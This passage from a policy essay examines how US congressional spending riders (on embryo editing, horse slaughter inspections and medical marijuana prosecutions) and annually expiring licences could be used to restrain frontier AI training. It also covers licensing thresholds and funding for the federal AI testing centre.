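Congress has to renew the rider every year, and came close to dropping it in 2019. Sanford Bishop, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, left the rider out of his bill and then accepted an amendment that restored it, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). If the rider lapsed, the FDA could again consider applications for embryo editing, but it could still reject them, so embryo editing would not automatically become legal.

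*Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House bill for fiscal year 2027 keeps the rider. Congress has not finished that year's spending laws, however. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, and one member of the Senate Appropriations Committee expects another lasting until February or March (Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Stopgaps normally carry forward the conditions in the laws they extend, so the rider should still bind the FDA.

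### Horse meat and private fees

A wealthy industry might offer to pay for the officials' work itself. In 2005, Congress used the same method against horse slaughterhouses by forbidding the Agriculture Department to spend money on inspecting horses. Federal law requires inspectors to examine animals before companies sell the meat, so the slaughterhouses asked to pay for the inspections, and the department agreed.

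A judge struck down the department's rule in 2007 because officials had not considered its environmental effects. Congress then extended the rider to cover inspections that companies paid for, and the 2026 spending law still cites the rule by section number. Until Congress extended the rider, private fees could have covered all of the inspectors' pay. A rider against AI permits would need a similar clause, since an AI company could easily afford to pay for an inspector.

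The horse slaughter rider also shows how an industry can begin to return when a rider lapses. Congress left the rider out of the budgets for fiscal years 2012 and 2013, and by the summer of 2013 the department was approving new plants. Lawsuits kept them closed until Congress restored it in January 2014. While American plants were closed, dealers shipped horses to Canada and Mexico for slaughter. The Government Accountability Office found that about 138,000 went to slaughter in 2010, nearly as many as before the closures. The rider helped keep horse slaughter out of the United States but mostly did not save the horses.

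### The marijuana rider and *McIntosh*

A rider can also protect private activity from the government. Marijuana is illegal under federal law, but many states allow patients to use it. In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from using funds to prevent listed states from "implementing their own State laws" on medical marijuana. The department kept prosecuting growers and sellers, arguing that the prosecutions did not prevent the states from doing anything.

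In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the rider barred the Justice Department from spending appropriated funds to prosecute people who had fully complied with their state's medical marijuana law. The ruling covered ten appeals from California and Washington State. One group of defendants had allegedly run four marijuana shops in the Los Angeles area, and officials said they had found more than 30,000 plants on another group's land near Fresno. The court sent the cases back so that the defendants could try to prove that they had fully complied with state law.

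Federal courts almost never halt a criminal prosecution partway through. The Ninth Circuit allowed an exception because Congress had expressly forbidden the spending. It reasoned that defendants could ask a judge to stop the spending even if they could not ask the judge to stop the prosecution itself. In a later case, a judge barred the government from spending any more on prosecuting two defendants who had already pleaded guilty. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order, according to Justia's *United States v. Pisarski* (2020).

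This protection lasts only while the rider is in force. The judges wrote in *McIntosh* that "Congress could appropriate funds for such prosecutions tomorrow", as quoted in Reason's *9th Circuit Says Feds May Not Prosecute State-Legal Medical Marijuana Suppliers*. Growing marijuana remained a federal crime, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so if the rider lapsed, a grower it had protected could still face trial for marijuana grown a few years earlier.

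Congress has renewed the rider every year. The version it passed in January 2026 covers 47 states but leaves out Nebraska, whose voters had legalised medical marijuana in 2024, according to Greenway's *Nebraska medical cannabis laws could soon be protected from federal interference*. A House committee has since approved a bill, by 32 votes to 28, that would keep protecting marijuana businesses from prosecutors for the coming year. Marijuana Moment reports that the same bill would also forbid officials from spending money to move marijuana to a less restrictive legal category.

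AI companies could benefit from a rider like the one in *McIntosh*. Suppose Congress required a licence to train frontier models, and a later Congress forbade the Commerce Department to spend money enforcing the requirement. The companies would still have a legal duty to get a licence, but the department could not spend money to punish them for ignoring it. A cautious company might apply anyway, since the next Congress could restore the money.

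### When a rider works

A spending rider stops a private activity only if the activity needs an official's approval to go ahead. Without such a permit requirement, the company can carry on even when the rider keeps officials from acting.

A rider can fail even when the activity requires a permit. It works only if the official's silence does not count as approval, which is why the embryo rider needs its second sentence. The official must also have no other money to use. The embryo rider covers funds made available "by this Act", while a nearby rider that protects growers of wine grapes and almonds from certain food safety rules covers funds from "this or any other Act". The broader wording would matter more for AI, because the Pentagon and some other departments received large sums outside the annual spending laws in 2025.

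Whether a rider can block an activity also depends on who created the permit requirement. Congress wrote the FDA's into law, so the agency cannot abolish it. An agency that created its requirement by regulation might respond to a rider by repealing the regulation, and companies would then need no permit at all, unless Congress also forbade the repeal.

### The approvals that AI companies need

AI companies already need some federal approvals, though none covers training.

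| Approval | What a rider could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to export advanced chips or controlled models | Lawful sales to buyers who need a licence, including many in China | Training in the United States |
| Connection to the electric grid | Very little | Most connections, and generators on site |
| Licence for a nuclear reactor | New commercial reactors | Data centres powered by gas, the grid or existing reactors |
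| Lease of federal land | New data centres at sites such as Oak Ridge | Data centres on private land |
| Approval of a model | Nothing, because no law requires approval | Training and release |

A rider would work best on chip exports. If Congress forbade the Commerce Department to process export licences for China, sales that require a licence would have to stop. But this would not slow American labs, and might help them by leaving more chips for them to buy. The department also sets many details of the chip controls by regulation, so it could weaken a rider by exempting certain chips from licensing.

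Export controls on models could affect work inside the United States more directly. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if the person works in California. If such controls covered a new model's weights, a lab with many foreign engineers might need licences for them, and a rider that blocked those licences would disrupt its research. The lab could still assign the work to American citizens and permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover.

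Congress has much less control over electricity. Utilities, regional grid operators and state commissions decide most questions about connecting a data centre, and none of them needs a federal appropriation to act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviews some of the terms, but a utility's proposed terms generally take effect after 60 days unless the commission intervenes. In October 2021 the commissioners split two to two over a new electricity market in the Southeast, and the market's rules took effect automatically. Congress could therefore remove an obstacle for data centres by refusing to pay the commission's staff.

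Nobody may operate a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a rider that barred the commission from spending money on new licences could block new reactors. The effect on AI would be small for several years, because most of the reactors that technology companies have agreed to support will not run until the 2030s. The Energy Department can also authorise some reactors, so Congress would need to restrict both agencies. Blocking leases of federal land would be simpler, but a company that lost a site at Oak Ridge could buy one elsewhere in Tennessee.

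Congress would have more influence if it required a permit closer to training. American labs currently need no licence to buy advanced chips or to train a model on a hundred thousand of them. If they needed one for either, a rider could halt new purchases or new training runs, however much money the labs had raised.

### A licence that expires

A permit requirement alone would not give Congress the same power it has over a public programme. A company with a permanent permit could ignore a later rider, since it would need nothing more from officials. If the permit expired every year, Congress could use a rider to block its renewal.

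Suppose Congress required an annual licence to train frontier models and funded the licensing office one year at a time. If the House refused to fund the office, nobody could renew a licence, and training would have to stop when the existing licences expired. Without new funding from Congress, training would end by default instead of continuing. Forty-one senators might therefore be able to stop a privately funded activity by blocking the funding, as they can sometimes stop a public one. This arrangement would also comply with *Chadha*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against one-chamber vetoes.

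A general rule of administrative law would frustrate this plan unless Congress made an exception. If a licence holder applies for renewal on time, its existing licence for a continuing activity normally stays valid until the agency makes a final decision. A reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, ran for about five years past the original end date of its licence while regulators considered its renewal. An AI company could apply on time and keep training for as long as Congress refused to fund a decision. To prevent this, the law would have to specify that the licence ends on its expiry date even if the agency has not decided on the renewal.

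The office would also need to depend on Congress for its money. If it could keep and spend the companies' fees without a yearly vote, refusing an appropriation would have no effect. The Supreme Court allowed a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress could instead require the office to get its approval each year before spending the fees, as it does for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

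Expiring licences would create a new danger, because Congress often fails to fund the government for reasons unrelated to any particular programme. If the stopgap runs out on 11 December, agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year, according to Trapnell. With expiring licences, a dispute over health insurance or border policy could halt the country's AI research by accident. Either side might also threaten to let the licences lapse to win something else. Congress could allow a grace period of perhaps 60 days, though a longer period would give companies more time to wait for Congress to give in.

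Lawmakers might also renew the licences as routinely as they have renewed the Defense Production Act. Once companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, few members would want to be responsible for making them useless. None of this is possible until Congress passes a licensing law, which needs the same large coalition as any other restriction on private AI.

### Setting the threshold

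A licensing law has to define which training needs a licence. President Biden's 2023 order and California's law both set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. This measure is convenient because a company can estimate the number before training starts. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A licence for individual training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them.

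Better training methods make any fixed threshold less useful over time. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of five each year. A threshold that catches a model at 10²⁶ operations today would have to fall to

10²⁶ ÷ 5 = 2 × 10²⁵

next year, and to 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, to keep catching models of the same ability. Computing also gets cheaper, so the lower threshold would cover more and more universities and small companies. Officials could adjust it by regulation, but a rider could forbid them to spend money on doing so.

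A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so this threshold suits a licence to use or release a model better than a licence to train one. It would also depend on testing. If the law required a licence only after federal testers found a dangerous ability, Congress could keep any model from needing one by cutting the testers' budget.

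The law could instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI computing in a year. A threshold of $1 billion would easily include Anthropic, however efficient its training became. It would miss a small company that cheaply improved somebody else's model, and might include a retailer that used AI only to recommend products. A spending threshold still seems the best starting point for an expiring licence, because only a few companies would have to renew and they could not avoid renewal by making each training run smaller.

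### Money for the testing centre

Congress can use the same power to weaken the officials who watch AI companies. The main federal office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and companies choose whether to let it test their models.

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI. These figures come from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for full funding in the following year. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the agreement as providing "no less than" $55 million for AI but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI. At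 its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends $10 million on computing for research every four and a half hours.

The administration has proposed raising CAISI's budget from its current $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion*, a set of slides from June. The increase is partly meant to promote American AI abroad, so not all of it would pay for safety tests. But the House bill would cut the account that pays for research at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by $119 million, or 14 per cent, to $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. NIST could still protect CAISI by cutting other research more deeply.

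No model needs CAISI's approval, so if Congress eliminated CAISI's budget, the companies would keep training and releasing models, and the government would know less about them. Opponents of AI in Congress therefore cannot put pressure on the companies by threatening to defund CAISI. Opponents of regulation, however, can weaken CAISI through its budget without passing any law about AI.

A permit requirement would reverse these incentives. If companies could not release a model until CAISI had tested it, they would want CAISI to be well staffed. For a similar reason, drug companies agreed in 1992 to pay fees that would help the FDA review their products faster. Industry funding might make the regulator too lenient, but its budget would be hard to cut.

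Permit offices also need money to catch people who act without permits. Congress gave the bureau that licenses chip exports 25 per cent more funding in 2026, for a total of $235 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for the increase. The group cites reports that earlier underfunding contributed to widespread smuggling of American chips into China. A rider that blocked licences but left too little money for enforcement could push buyers towards smugglers.

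### Riders that the executive ignores

A rider forbids officials to spend money for a particular purpose, but those officials work for the president. Congress cannot physically stop them from spending, so it relies largely on the executive to obey. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* explains that this usually worked because agencies knew that members of Congress who felt ignored could cut their funding or add harsher riders the following year. Government lawyers therefore enforced the rules internally, and courts seldom had to.

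In 2011, the White House science office spent about $3,500 on meetings and a dinner with Chinese officials, although a spending rider barred it from using money for bilateral work with China. The Justice Department advised that the rider unconstitutionally interfered with diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the spending had broken the law, but nobody was prosecuted. Congress cut the office's budget by about a third the next year, which was probably a more effective punishment than a court could have imposed.

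That punishment works less well against a president who already wants the agency to shrink, or who doesn't accept Congress's authority over the money. In August 2025 President Trump told Congress that he wanted to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. Aid groups sued. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion while the case continued, reasoning that the 1974 law on withheld funds probably did not allow private groups to bring the suit.

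*The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (September 2026) notes that the Court has also tended to send disputes over federal money to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award compensation but generally cannot order an agency to change its behaviour. According to the article, the justices may yet expand judicial enforcement, particularly against presidents who refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated. Lower courts have already become less deferential.

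Most of these disputes concern a president who refuses to spend. A president who defied an AI rider would instead be spending money on something Congress had forbidden, such as staff to issue licences. *McIntosh* shows that courts can stop forbidden spending, but the defendants there had a reason to challenge the spending, because the government was using the money to prosecute them. If the Commerce Department illegally issued a licence to an AI company, the company would have no reason to sue. A competitor might have grounds to sue, but a citizen worried about the model probably would not.

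The embryo rider partly addresses this problem. It forbids the FDA to spend money on an application and also prevents the permission sought from taking legal effect. An AI rider could likewise void any licence issued in defiance of it. A president might still order officials to issue one, and might promise not to prosecute the company for using it. But that promise would not bind the next president, and the lenders behind a data centre costing tens of billions of dollars would have to consider how much they could lose if the licence turned out to be invalid.
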